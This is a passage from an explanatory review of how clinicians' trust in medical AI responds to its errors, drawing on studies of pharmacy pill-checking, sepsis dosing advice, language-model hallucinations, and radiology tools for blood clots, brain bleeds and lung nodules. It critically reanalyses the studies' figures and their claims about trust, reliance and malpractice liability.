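All of these systems failed far more often than anyone would accept in practice. Kim and colleagues suggest that errors in a highly accurate system may be more surprising and may affect trust differently. A rare error could well reduce trust more than a common one. The finding that later errors changed trust less than early ones supports this, since a pharmacist who sees few errors has less chance to get used to them. But a long record of right answers also gives her good reason to treat one mistake as an exception. In the experiment by Yang and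 colleagues, the size of each change in trust did not differ significantly between aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, but all three were well below 98.5%.

Lester and colleagues put the average American community pharmacy at about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. At 98.5% accuracy, the AI would misidentify about 18 of them. Nearly all of these errors would be wrong rejections, because nearly all bottles are filled correctly. If 1% of bottles contained the wrong drug and the AI was equally accurate on those, it would approve a wrong one at most about once every five or six weeks. The experiments included this dangerous error in a single sitting, but pharmacists would rarely see it in everyday work.

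It is also unclear whether pharmacists act differently after their trust ratings fall. A pharmacist might cut her rating from 80 to 60 and still accept the next bottle because the pills look right and the boxes are green. Both pill experiments recorded each pharmacist's rating after every bottle and her decision on the next, so the researchers could check whether pharmacists follow the AI less often after a large drop, but neither paper on trust reports that analysis.

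## Unsafe or implausible advice at the bedside

The Michigan pharmacists could learn after every bottle whether the AI had been right by checking the pills against the prescription. A doctor deciding how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis over the next hour has no comparable way to check the AI's advice, even afterwards, because the patient's recovery or death may not have depended on the dose.

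Wrong treatment advice can also do harm sooner than a misread image. A mistaken mammogram rating usually leads to another test before treatment, but a drug infused at the wrong rate can act within minutes. Yet researchers have studied treatment advice much less than diagnosis. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 covered diagnosis and 26 covered treatment. Only six of those 26 judged the AI by whether it changed clinicians' decisions or made those decisions safer.

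Two research groups have studied AI advice on treating sepsis in intensive care. Sepsis causes low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). Far too much or too little of either can kill, and specialists disagree about the best doses.

### Taking part of the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians from an American hospital system to think aloud while deciding on screen how to treat four real patients from a hospital database. Fifteen of the clinicians were attending physicians, the most senior grade.

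The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a model that uses reinforcement learning, a method of finding the actions that lead to the best eventual outcome. It recommends doses, whereas the sepsis alert at the University of Michigan only warned staff. It sorts patients into 750 groups by measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. For each group, it chooses from 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, and recommends the one it estimates will most improve survival. Nobody knows how good this advice is, because old records can't show what would have happened to the same patients on different doses.

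Each clinician treated one patient without the AI and then three with it. The first recommendation was plain text. The second came with a chart of the measurements that had most influenced how the model classified the patient, and the third with a chart comparing five possible treatments. The researchers picked patients for whom the model disagreed with what clinicians had most often done. They then sorted the participants by how they used the advice.

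| Group | Clinicians | Decisions with AI | AI had no effect | Decision changed fully to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiated | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Considered it | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Trusted it | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Clinicians who ignored the AI were usually confident in their own plan. One refused to start a vasopressor, believing that the patient's high blood sugar was making her lose fluid. The advice still made some of them doubt their decisions, though they did not change them.

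Clinicians who negotiated judged each part of the advice separately. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or delay one drug until the patient had responded to the other. One would normally have tried fluid first but accepted the AI's vasopressor recommendation, reasoning that "it's a coin toss anyway". The three who considered the advice accepted or rejected it as a whole, and accepted it when they were unsure. The two in the "trust" group accepted at least part of every recommendation. "Trust" here describes reliance, and inexperience does not explain it, since both were attending physicians.

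Agreement alone is a poor measure of how much the AI influenced clinicians. They chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they could see its advice (roughly 30 of 72), but also in 33% of decisions when they could not. Judging by what they said aloud, the AI fully changed only 12 decisions and partly influenced another 15.

### When a recommendation looked wrong

One physician said "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI" after it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure the physician did not consider low. Another compared a recommended dose of 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". That dose probably came from how the model's developers divided past doses into five levels. Most four-hour periods in the records involved little fluid, so even the middle level was low.

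These remarks show irritation with a particular recommendation, but not what happened to trust afterwards. Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure trust over time, but their impression was that participants kept a fixed level of trust or scepticism, whatever kind of patient they were treating. Participants received only three recommendations each and were not told how the patients fared, so they had little reason to revise their trust.

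Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow treatment guidelines and counted departures against it. That is sensible with an unproven tool. But such a model is meant to find better treatments than the usual ones, and a clinician who judges it by the guidelines would mistake a real improvement for an error.

Clinical practice would not easily show who was right, either. Several participants said they would give fluid, watch the patient for an hour or two, and add a vasopressor if the blood pressure did not rise. A doctor who does this learns something about her own choice but nothing direct about the advice she set aside, because the patient never received it. A radiologist who overrules an AI can at least compare both judgments with the biopsy result.

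### Extreme doses in a simulated ward

Festor and colleagues at Imperial College London got around the lack of a right answer by testing advice that most specialists would call dangerous. The 38 intensive care doctors in the experiment each assessed six patients with sepsis in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a vasopressor, then saw a sham AI's recommendation on a large screen and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

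"Unsafe" meant an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. One such recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

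Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 76 unsafe recommendations. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and let about 13 through. They asked for a second opinion on roughly seven of those 13, which would probably have caught the problem. In total, they stopped or escalated 92% of the unsafe recommendations.

The paper's abstract contrasts this 92% with the 29% of safe recommendations that doctors rejected. The comparison is uneven because only the 92% includes requests for a second opinion, which doctors made after 36% of the safe recommendations. The comparable figure for safe advice must be between 36% and 65%, depending on how often the same doctor both rejected the advice and requested a second opinion. Doctors clearly distinguished unsafe advice from safe advice, but less sharply than the abstract suggests.

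Junior doctors stopped unsafe advice about as often as senior ones (79% and 83%), but they asked for a second opinion far more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28%. Giving juniors such a tool on a night shift with no senior doctor within reach would remove much of the protection that second opinions provide. Pressure from colleagues can also lead doctors to accept unsafe advice. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and two juniors who had decided to stop the advice gave in.

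### Rejecting the advice and still moving towards it

Doctors can reject an unsafe dose and still be influenced by it when they prescribe. In an analysis by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. Before they saw any advice, their doses differed from the group's average by only 0.04.

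The change in dose, as a share of the gap between the doctor's first dose and the AI's, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a doctor plans a dose of 0.10 and moves a fifth of the way towards whatever the AI recommends. If it recommends 0.15, she ends at 0.11. If it recommends 0.50, she ends at 0.18, yet this case counts as a success in the stop rate because she would never let a machine give 0.50.

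The pattern was different for fluids, which doctors changed by an average of 80 ml an hour after safe advice and 40 ml an hour after unsafe advice. In at least one scenario, the doctors who changed the dose most in response to unsafe advice were also those who asked for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected the dose. Still, an extreme recommendation can change what the patient receives even if the doctor does not accept it.

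Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest how they recognised unsafe advice. They made 37% more fixations on the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but looked at its explanations hardly more than usual. They also didn't go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong, so the dose itself was apparently enough to alarm them.

This is weak evidence against explanations, because the researchers showed the same ones with the safe and unsafe versions of each case. A doctor who studied the explanations closely would have found no flaw specific to the unsafe dose. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest difference in attention.

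Neither Imperial paper measured trust. The researchers controlled for any effect of an unsafe recommendation on later cases rather than studying it. They always began with safe advice and varied the order of the rest, so that any doubts about the AI would not always affect decisions about the same patients.

### Severe errors and obvious ones

The Imperial doctors let through about one unsafe recommendation in six, while the mammography readers in Milan followed about a third of the ratings that researchers had shifted by one category. These results don't establish that clinicians catch severe errors more reliably than subtle ones, because the two experiments differed in their tasks and questions, and neither varied the severity of the errors while keeping everything else the same.

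The Imperial errors were conspicuous as well as severe, and doctors may have caught them because they were conspicuous. Anyone who prescribes a drug is likely to notice a grossly excessive dose. A litre of fluid looks ordinary, yet it could be just as dangerous to a patient with a failing heart. Nagendran and colleagues chose extreme errors to find a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. They did not test borderline doses, which might make many doctors uneasy without meeting the definition of unsafe.

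The conditions also made it easier for the doctors to catch bad advice. They were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. A busy doctor using an approved product might accept more bad advice.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented content, in 6.5% of its responses, but often described them as mild. In one example, AMIE assumed the patient's sex. Cardiologists working with AMIE identified most of its hallucinations, which is reassuring, but because many were mild, this provides little evidence about how often cardiologists would catch dangerous ones.

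When the cardiologists questioned AMIE about a hallucination, it corrected itself. This may help repair trust, but correcting one answer is poor evidence that the next will be sound.

In intensive care, nearly every dose could do serious harm, so a rule for checking based on potential harm would have clinicians check everything. They need to know which dangerous errors look normal.

### Wrong advice in fluent prose

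A language model's severe errors can be worded as confidently as its correct answers. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested how far physicians follow such errors. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or ones with deliberate, clinically significant errors.

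Physicians who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who did, the effect on them was about 1.4 times the average difference between the groups.

The result shows that a course on AI does not make physicians immune to automation bias, even when they are free not to use the tool. Because every physician had taken the course, the study cannot show whether it helped. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares erroneous advice with error-free advice. Like the Cologne mammography experiment, it has no baseline without AI, so the benefit of good advice may account for some of the gap.

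Physicians may sense that something is wrong with an AI's answer and still not improve their own. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered again after seeing a language model's response, and once more after seeing its reasoning. When the response was what the researchers call biased, physicians rated the AI less favourably, but their answers tended to stay the same or get worse, and seeing the reasoning did not help.

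The estimates are extremely imprecise. The odds ratio for an unchanged or worse answer was 46, with a confidence interval from about 6 to nearly 5,900. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the physician may have kept a correct diagnosis or received no help with a wrong one. Still, the study suggests that rating the AI's answer low does not guarantee a better decision.

### Reasoning that made no medical sense

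The rare-disease researchers hoped that visible reasoning would protect physicians from bad answers. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about how visible reasoning affects trust. They tested AICare, which plots a patient's risk over time, lists the measurements behind it and adds a summary by a language model. It predicts death within a year for dialysis patients and premature birth for women expecting more than one baby.

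Sixteen clinicians from three hospital departments in China took part, 13 in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics. They included nurses and medical students as well as physicians. Each assessed five past cases with AICare and five without it. The researchers deliberately included some cases that the model had got wrong, but never told participants the outcomes.

In interviews with nine clinicians, several objected to the reasoning the system displayed. A chief physician distrusted the system after it prioritised cystatin C, a substance in the blood, with no basis in medical knowledge. A senior nurse suspected that it overemphasised uric acid. Another chief physician pointed out that the summary had flagged "digestive system disease" in a patient whose record showed none, and said a doctor can't trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense.

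Zhu and colleagues conclude that unless the reasoning is medically sound, "visibility accelerates the loss of trust", and they describe immediate and catastrophic drops. Their trust questionnaire cannot show such drops because participants completed it only once, at the end. The average score then was 5.18 out of 7, well above the midpoint. Some participants may have lost a great deal of trust, but establishing that would require an earlier score.

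The word "accelerates" also implies a comparison with a system that doesn't show its reasoning, but the control condition in this study had no AI. To test the claim, researchers could show everyone the same predictions, reveal the reasons to a random half, and ask for a trust rating after each case. So far, the claim rests on a few interview remarks. Even the chief physician who complained about the digestive disease said she used AICare to check whether her own thinking fitted the data.

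Other experiments give mixed support. One clinician in the sepsis study by Sivaraman's team rejected a recommendation after failing to see why low blood urea nitrogen should call for fluids. But in Jabbour's experiment, heatmaps that highlighted bones instead of lungs gave clinicians no significant protection. A sentence naming a disease the patient does not have is much easier to recognise as absurd than a coloured patch on a collarbone.

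Clinicians also differ in how closely they examine a system's reasoning. In screen recordings of 12 AICare users, the nine with more than five years' experience inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the three juniors. If that holds more widely, implausible reasoning would mostly reduce trust among senior users, while juniors, who are less able to judge the predictions without help, would trust the system as much as before.

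Reasoning that seems implausible is not always wrong. One physician, who usually watched albumin and potassium, noticed that AICare emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this "opened up my thinking" and that she would look into the research. Her colleague had reacted to cystatin C with distrust. Neither learned whether the prediction was correct, so each judged the system by how reasonable its explanation seemed. Trust revised this way can become better calibrated only if reasonable explanations usually accompany correct predictions.

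The false statement about digestive disease came from the language model that wrote the summary. A separate model calculated the risk, so the error is a good reason to doubt the summary but a much weaker reason to doubt the risk curve. A clinician who rejects both may discard a useful prediction. Zhu and colleagues propose linking each statement in the summary to the data behind it. With these links, the physician could have seen at once that the record showed no digestive disease, ignored that sentence, and judged the risk estimate separately.

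## Radiology tools over months and years of use

Clinicians in experiments usually work with an unfamiliar AI for an hour or two. A radiologist who uses the same tool for years has many more chances to revise her trust in it, but nobody tells her after each case whether the tool was right. She may find out when a patient comes back for another scan or a colleague questions her report. Sometimes staff complain until the hospital acts, as happened with the sepsis alert at the University of Michigan.

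### Five years of blood clot alerts

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated patients. The working paper *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a large academic health system that introduced software to look for these clots on CT scans. The first of the system's eight sites began using the software in August 2019 and the last in July 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert and a heatmap over the suspicious spot. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark.

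The researchers compared the software's answer with the radiologist's signed report for 53,880 scans. In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the alerts. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans that the software had marked as clear.

Over the whole period, radiologists agreed with 84% of alerts and 97% of clear results. Most of this gap comes from the rarity of clots, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret it as a sign that radiologists accept clear results more readily. The software alone reported a clot in 1.74% of all scans and the radiologist alone in 1.57%, so the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common. Disagreement with alerts looks much larger as a percentage because only 11% of scans had an alert.

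The study did not measure trust, and its agreement rates are an imperfect measure of reliance. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so a radiologist who agreed with the alert may have already found the clot herself, or may have noticed it only after the alert.

### Learning or automation bias?

Radiologists may have rejected fewer alerts because they learned that the alerts were usually right, which would be calibration, or because they gradually stopped checking, which would be growing automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave the question open. The answer depends on how many alerts were false, which the study does not establish.

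The fall in rejected alerts, from 30 per 100 in the first year to 12 in the second, could mean that radiologists got better or worse at judging them. If 12 of every 100 alerts were false, radiologists must have dismissed at least 18 real clots per 100 alerts in the first year, and could have rejected exactly the right alerts in the second. If 30 were false, they could have been right every time in the first year, but in the second they accepted at least 18 false alarms per 100 alerts and presumably put some patients on blood thinners unnecessarily.

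Follow-up scans could in principle show who had been right. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days, but the radiologist and the software had disagreed about very few of them. The table gives counts worked back from the paper's percentages. (One caption in the paper gives larger totals, but its statistical tests fit these numbers.)

| Who reported a clot on the first scan | Patients with a second scan | Second scan: neither reported a clot | Second scan: both did | Second scan: only the radiologist did |
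|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the software | 26 | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| Only the radiologist | 48 | 26 | 7 | 15 |

The paper emphasises that when radiologists had rejected an alert, the disagreement never recurred on the second scan. This was mostly because the software dropped its finding, which it did in 18 of the 26 patients. A radiologist diagnosed a clot on the second scan in only nine. Those nine diagnoses do not prove that the first radiologist was wrong, because a new clot can form within a month. Patients who return for another scan are also likely to be those who still have symptoms. With only 26 patients, the estimate is imprecise, and the true share with a clot on the second scan could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

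The second row is harder to interpret because a radiologist's diagnosis of a clot normally leads to treatment, and the clot may be gone a month later. Even when the radiologist and the software both reported a clot on the first scan, both reported one again in only 36% of second scans. A clear second scan is therefore weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong.

Radiologists also probably learned little from these follow-up scans, because there were so few. Only 26 rejected alerts had one, or about one for every six or seven radiologists over five years, and a different radiologist may have read the second scan. The alerts themselves were a better source of feedback, since a radiologist can often see whether a marked artery contains a clot. Radiologists could plausibly have learned something from the alerts, though not about the clots that the software missed.

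The average rate at which radiologists found clots that the software had missed hardly changed, which is modest evidence against a general decline in vigilance. However, the median radiologist's rate fell steadily, so a minority who often overruled the software when it reported no clot may have kept the average up.

The mortality data are also inconclusive. The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, but 30-day mortality rose from 4.3% before the software to 5.1% after it, more than chance would readily explain. The patients had also changed, with emergency departments ordering 75% of the later scans, up from 56%, and the later period included the pandemic.

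### Different people, different hospitals

Part of the fall in disagreement may come from changes in which sites and radiologists were counted. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues averaged the rates across sites and counted years from the first introduction in 2019, so sites that joined later entered the average partway through. If radiologists at those sites rejected fewer alerts from the start, the average would have fallen without anyone revising their trust. Staff turnover could have had the same effect, since the average radiologist read these scans in only about 20 separate months after the software arrived.

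The diagnosis rate is a further reason for doubt. If radiologists went from accepting 70% of alerts to accepting 88%, and the software kept flagging 11% of scans, they should have diagnosed about two more clots per 100 scans. The paper reports no discernible change. Monthly rates varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide a rise of that size, but the software may also have begun to raise fewer false alarms, leaving radiologists less to reject.

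A panel of experts could largely settle whether radiologists learned from experience or grew more biased by rereading the scans behind a sample of each year's alerts, without seeing the software's answer or the original report. If radiologists had learned, a larger share of their rejections would be correct in later years. If automation bias had grown, they would accept a larger share of false alarms. Following the same radiologists from year to year would also help.

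Radiologists still differed widely after five years, with some rejecting half of the alerts and others almost none. The 95th-percentile rejection rate fell from about 65% in the first year to 30% by the second, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much to the alerts at first and then returned to relying more on their own judgment.

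That is possible, but many of the individual rejection rates are based on only a few alerts. Half of the 169 radiologists in the comparison read only about 23 scans each, which would include two or three alerts. A radiologist who received two alerts and rejected one would have a rejection rate of 50%, however much she trusted the software. The highest and lowest rates may therefore belong mostly to radiologists who seldom used the software.

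Experience made no clear difference, unlike in the mammography experiment in Cologne, where inexperienced readers did worst when the advice was wrong. How radiologists used the alerts may matter more. The software recorded whether they moved the cursor over its picture of the suspected clot. Radiologists who did so for about a quarter of alerts rejected 9% of them, while those who did so least often and those who did so most often each rejected about 19%.

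The researchers suggest that the first group bypassed the software, while the second examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. The two groups would then have the same rejection rate, so a department that monitored only that rate could not tell them apart.

### Trusting the AI when it agrees

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of radiologists about their trust in a commercial program that detects bleeding in or around the brain. The 65 respondents, 23 of them neuroradiologists, read scans remotely for a national American network that had given them the program.

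| Statement, in shortened form | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
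| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |
| I examine a scan less thoroughly if the AI calls it negative | 6.2% |
| I would recommend that we keep using the AI | 29.2% |

The 3.1% figure represents two people. In the comments, respondents complained most often about false alarms, which they blamed on harmless calcium deposits, patient movement and streaks in the image. Some also said the AI's result arrived after they had dictated the report. One worried that a late result "could potentially 'frame' me" if it contradicted a finished report.

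An AI second reader is useful mainly when the radiologist is wrong and the AI disagrees with her. If they agree, the report stays the same. Agreement may save a doubtful radiologist some time, but it can also reassure her when both have missed a bleed. A radiologist who trusts the AI only when it agrees with her therefore gets few corrections from it.

Distrusting the AI when it disagrees with a radiologist can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding and a good radiologist finds 48 of them unaided. The software flags the two she missed, along with 95 healthy scans that she correctly cleared. It is right in only two of these 97 disagreements, so accepting every alert would add 95 false diagnoses. Dismissing every alert would leave both missed bleeds undetected. If she looks again at all 97 scans without assuming that the software is right, she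 may find both.

The survey does not show which of these the respondents do. More than a third said the AI made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed, which suggests that some look again when the AI disagrees with them. The other 63 radiologists did not necessarily distrust the AI in such cases, because "neutral" answers also counted as not agreeing.

Self-reports of vigilance are even less reliable. Only four of the 65 said they examined a scan less thoroughly after a negative result. In the Nottingham mammography experiment, by contrast, readers using the software found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did when reading alone. The two studies differed in software, task and mix of cases, so comparing them cannot show how far the teleradiologists misjudge themselves. But a radiologist who looks a little less carefully at unmarked scans may well not notice doing so. Del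 Gaizo and colleagues also warn that respondents may have given the answer they thought a good radiologist should give.

Radiologists in the clot study accepted 84% of alerts, but most of those alerts probably marked clots they would have found anyway. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that people defer to AI in practice while denying it in surveys. To compare trust with behaviour properly, researchers would need to link each radiologist's survey answers to a record of how often that radiologist changed their mind after seeing the AI's answer, which is impossible with an anonymous survey.

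### The rules that staff in Brisbane made

The survey recorded the radiologists' opinions at a single point in time, so it could not show how they had formed them. Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, followed a public hospital in Brisbane from a year before it introduced an AI system for chest CT scans until a year after. They conducted 43 interviews with radiologists, registrars (trainees) and radiographers, interviewing nine people more than once.

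Before the AI system was introduced, many staff expected it to save time. One registrar thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". During the eight-week introduction, staff complained about inaccurate results and too many extra images. A registrar found that it marked things that weren't nodules (small spots in the lung that can be an early sign of cancer), so had to check the original images. A consultant later complained that it had circled faeces in the bowel. Another consultant compared it to a "registrar with clever ideas, but they're all wrong".

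Most of the errors they described were false alarms, which cluttered the scans and made correct marks harder to use. A consultant who has to check 20 circles on a scan may stop before she reaches the correct one.

The hospital gave little guidance on how to use the results, so staff made their own rules. These included:

- writing the report first, then looking at the AI's output, and seldom changing the report
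- finding the nodules oneself and then comparing them with the AI's
- using the AI as a final checklist for complicated scans with many findings
- using its marks to locate a finding, but going back to the normal images to decide what it was
- ignoring it altogether

One consultant held finished reports for a few hours before signing them, in case more AI results arrived. This protected against missing a late result but delayed the reports.

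These rules are a form of trust renegotiation, since most of them limit when and how far to rely on the system. But each clinician set their own rules, so whether a patient's scan got an AI check could depend on the consultant, and the department had no easy way to know whether it had been done.

The rules were also based on little feedback. Before the AI was introduced, one consultant knew of no way to report problems with new hospital systems. Staff later described poor communication between radiologists, technical staff and the company, and some radiographers did not know that the AI had been introduced. The interviews include no example of a clinician reporting a particular false mark and hearing back from the company.

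Naicker and colleagues conclude that early mistrust persisted even after the system's performance improved, which would mean that some staff were relying on an outdated opinion. But the mistrust may have been a fair response to continuing failures. In the same study, some problems with connecting the system to the hospital's software had eased after a year, but staff still reported poor accuracy, unreliability and delays. The study did not measure accuracy independently. Few people were interviewed more than once, so it is hard to tell whether individuals held on to their first impressions.

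### A Swedish department with more trust

Staff in a Swedish radiology department were much happier with their AI. Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues interviewed 12 of its 40 employees, seven of them radiologists, for *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*. One technologist said the AI very rarely flagged a false finding. Most complaints were about the software freezing, lagging or logging people out.

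The department had also introduced its AI differently. Its own radiologists pushed for it and tested it on local cases before launch, between a hundred and a thousand by one radiologist's recollection. A "super user", a radiologist who worked with the tool daily, answered colleagues' questions and told the company what they wanted changed in its appearance or in how it presented results. Staff in Brisbane had no such way to request changes. The study does not report whether the company also changed the model in response to clinicians' reports of wrong findings.

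The two hospitals used different products, so trust may have been higher at the Swedish hospital because its product was more accurate, not because of the local testing or the super user. Staff also volunteered for the interviews, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented, as Nilsen and colleagues acknowledge.

One Swedish radiologist said they reviewed images in parallel with the AI, "and if it matches, you gain trust". Agreement is a poor test when most patients are healthy. In the clot study, about 90% of scans showed no clot, so a program that never raised an alert would have matched the radiologists on about 90% of them while missing every clot. A better test is how often the AI and the radiologist agree on scans that do show disease, and who turns out to be right when they disagree.

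### Reading first and the fear of a lawsuit

Several Brisbane radiologists chose on their own to read the scan before looking at the AI's answer. In the Milan mammogram experiment, forming an opinion first gave little if any protection against wrong ratings. A department may have another reason to require reading the scan first, because it could change what happens to a radiologist who disagrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong.

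*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people acted as jurors in an invented case. In the case, a patient came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and had a brain scan. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone with a brain bleed, and suffered permanent brain damage.

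In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again with it. The participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

| Workflow | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| One reading, with the AI's result | 106 of 142 (75%) |
| One reading without the AI, then another with it | 74 of 140 (53%) |

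Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who read the images once than against one who read them twice, though the increase calculated from the counts is about 41%. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most jurors still sided against the radiologist who read the images twice.

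Both radiologists saw the same correct alert before making their final decision, and both made the same mistake. The second reading did not help the patient, but it apparently made the radiologist seem more careful. The experiment does not separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's result on the screen, would help separate them. Individuals responding to a written story may also judge differently from a jury that has heard expert witnesses and deliberated.

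Fear of a lawsuit can make clinicians rely on an AI more than they trust it. A third of the teleradiologists felt legally vulnerable when overriding their AI. Grayson Baird, one of the experiment's researchers, argues in Penn State's account that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. These incentives could also explain part of the fall in rejected alerts in the clot study, even if radiologists' beliefs about the software did not change.

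A recorded first reading might reduce this pressure by making it less risky to disagree with the AI. Nobody has shown that it does, since the experiment tested jurors, not radiologists. It also covered only a case in which the AI was right. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm needs no defence in court, but when she decides, she does not know whether the alarm is false.

Reading twice also takes longer. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein, who worked on this experiment and the earlier chest X-ray one, says that each practice will have to weigh the extra time against the legal protection. He also says that measuring how different workflows affect accuracy will require studies in which radiologists read the same cases under each workflow. The same team had found that jurors who knew how often an AI made mistakes were more lenient towards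 a radiologist who wrongly overruled it. A hospital that measures its AI's error rate may therefore protect its radiologists legally as well as help them calibrate their trust.

### Keeping a log of disagreements

A hospital can find possible AI errors by recording each case where the radiologist and the AI disagree. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues in effect built such a log retrospectively by matching the software's predictions with the signed reports. Their log would contain about 1,800 disagreements from 53,880 scans (33 per 1,000), which a department could realistically review.

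But researchers can't identify the most informative cases from a log built from final reports. Suppose a radiologist sees no clot, reads the alert, changes her mind and reports one. The log counts this as agreement, although the software either corrected a mistake or caused one. A useful entry would contain her first opinion, the AI's answer, her final report and, once known, the patient's actual diagnosis. With the first three, researchers could have measured how often radiologists changed their minds to match the clot software each year, and the fourth would have shown whether they were right to.

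Log entries that don't record an outcome are easy to misread, because a disagreement does not necessarily mean that the AI was wrong. Radiologists also disagree with each other, in 1% to 3% of chest X-rays according to studies cited in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*. A log of disagreements omits every case in which the radiologist and the AI made the same error.

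Some radiologists may dislike leaving a record of each time they overruled the AI. *Radiologist burnout* notes that in some hospitals the AI's findings stay permanently on the stored images, so that record exists anyway. There, a log that includes the radiologist's reasons and her correct rejections might protect her more than it exposes her. None of these studies tested whether keeping a log improves clinicians' later decisions.

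### Reviewing failures together

A clinician working alone may see too few failures to learn from them. In the clot study, radiologists found a clot that the software had missed about once in every 64 scans. The average radiologist read about ten of these scans a month, so would have caught such a miss roughly twice a year. The whole hospital system read 1,200 to 1,600 scans a month and would have had about 20 examples in that time. If the radiologists had reviewed these examples together, they might have noticed patterns, such as the software missing clots in a particular part of the lung or on poor-quality scans.

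One Brisbane consultant similarly suggested a monthly session on AI cases as part of the department's routine teaching. In Sweden, staff already discussed problems informally with more experienced colleagues. Informal discussion is quick, but it spreads whatever people happen to remember, and they are more likely to retell a ridiculous false alarm than a small clot that nobody marked. There is no direct evidence from either hospital that reviewing cases together brings clinicians' trust more in line with the system's accuracy.

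Naicker and colleagues also recommend starting in "shadow mode", where the software analyses real patients' scans but its results don't influence their care. This would let a department find and fix the worst problems before most staff form an opinion of the software. It would also provide independent answers from the radiologist and the software for every scan, which is impossible once radiologists see the AI's output before they report. Brisbane's experience suggests that a small trial is not enough. Four radiologists tested the system there in 2021 and reported good experiences, but their colleagues later encountered the false alarms and clutter.

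Shadow mode and disagreement logs both miss cases where the radiologist and the AI overlook the same thing. To find them, a department would have to reread some of the scans that both had called clear. If one in 200 of these contained a clot, rereading 100 a month would find one every two months on average, so learning what kind of clot both tend to miss could take years.
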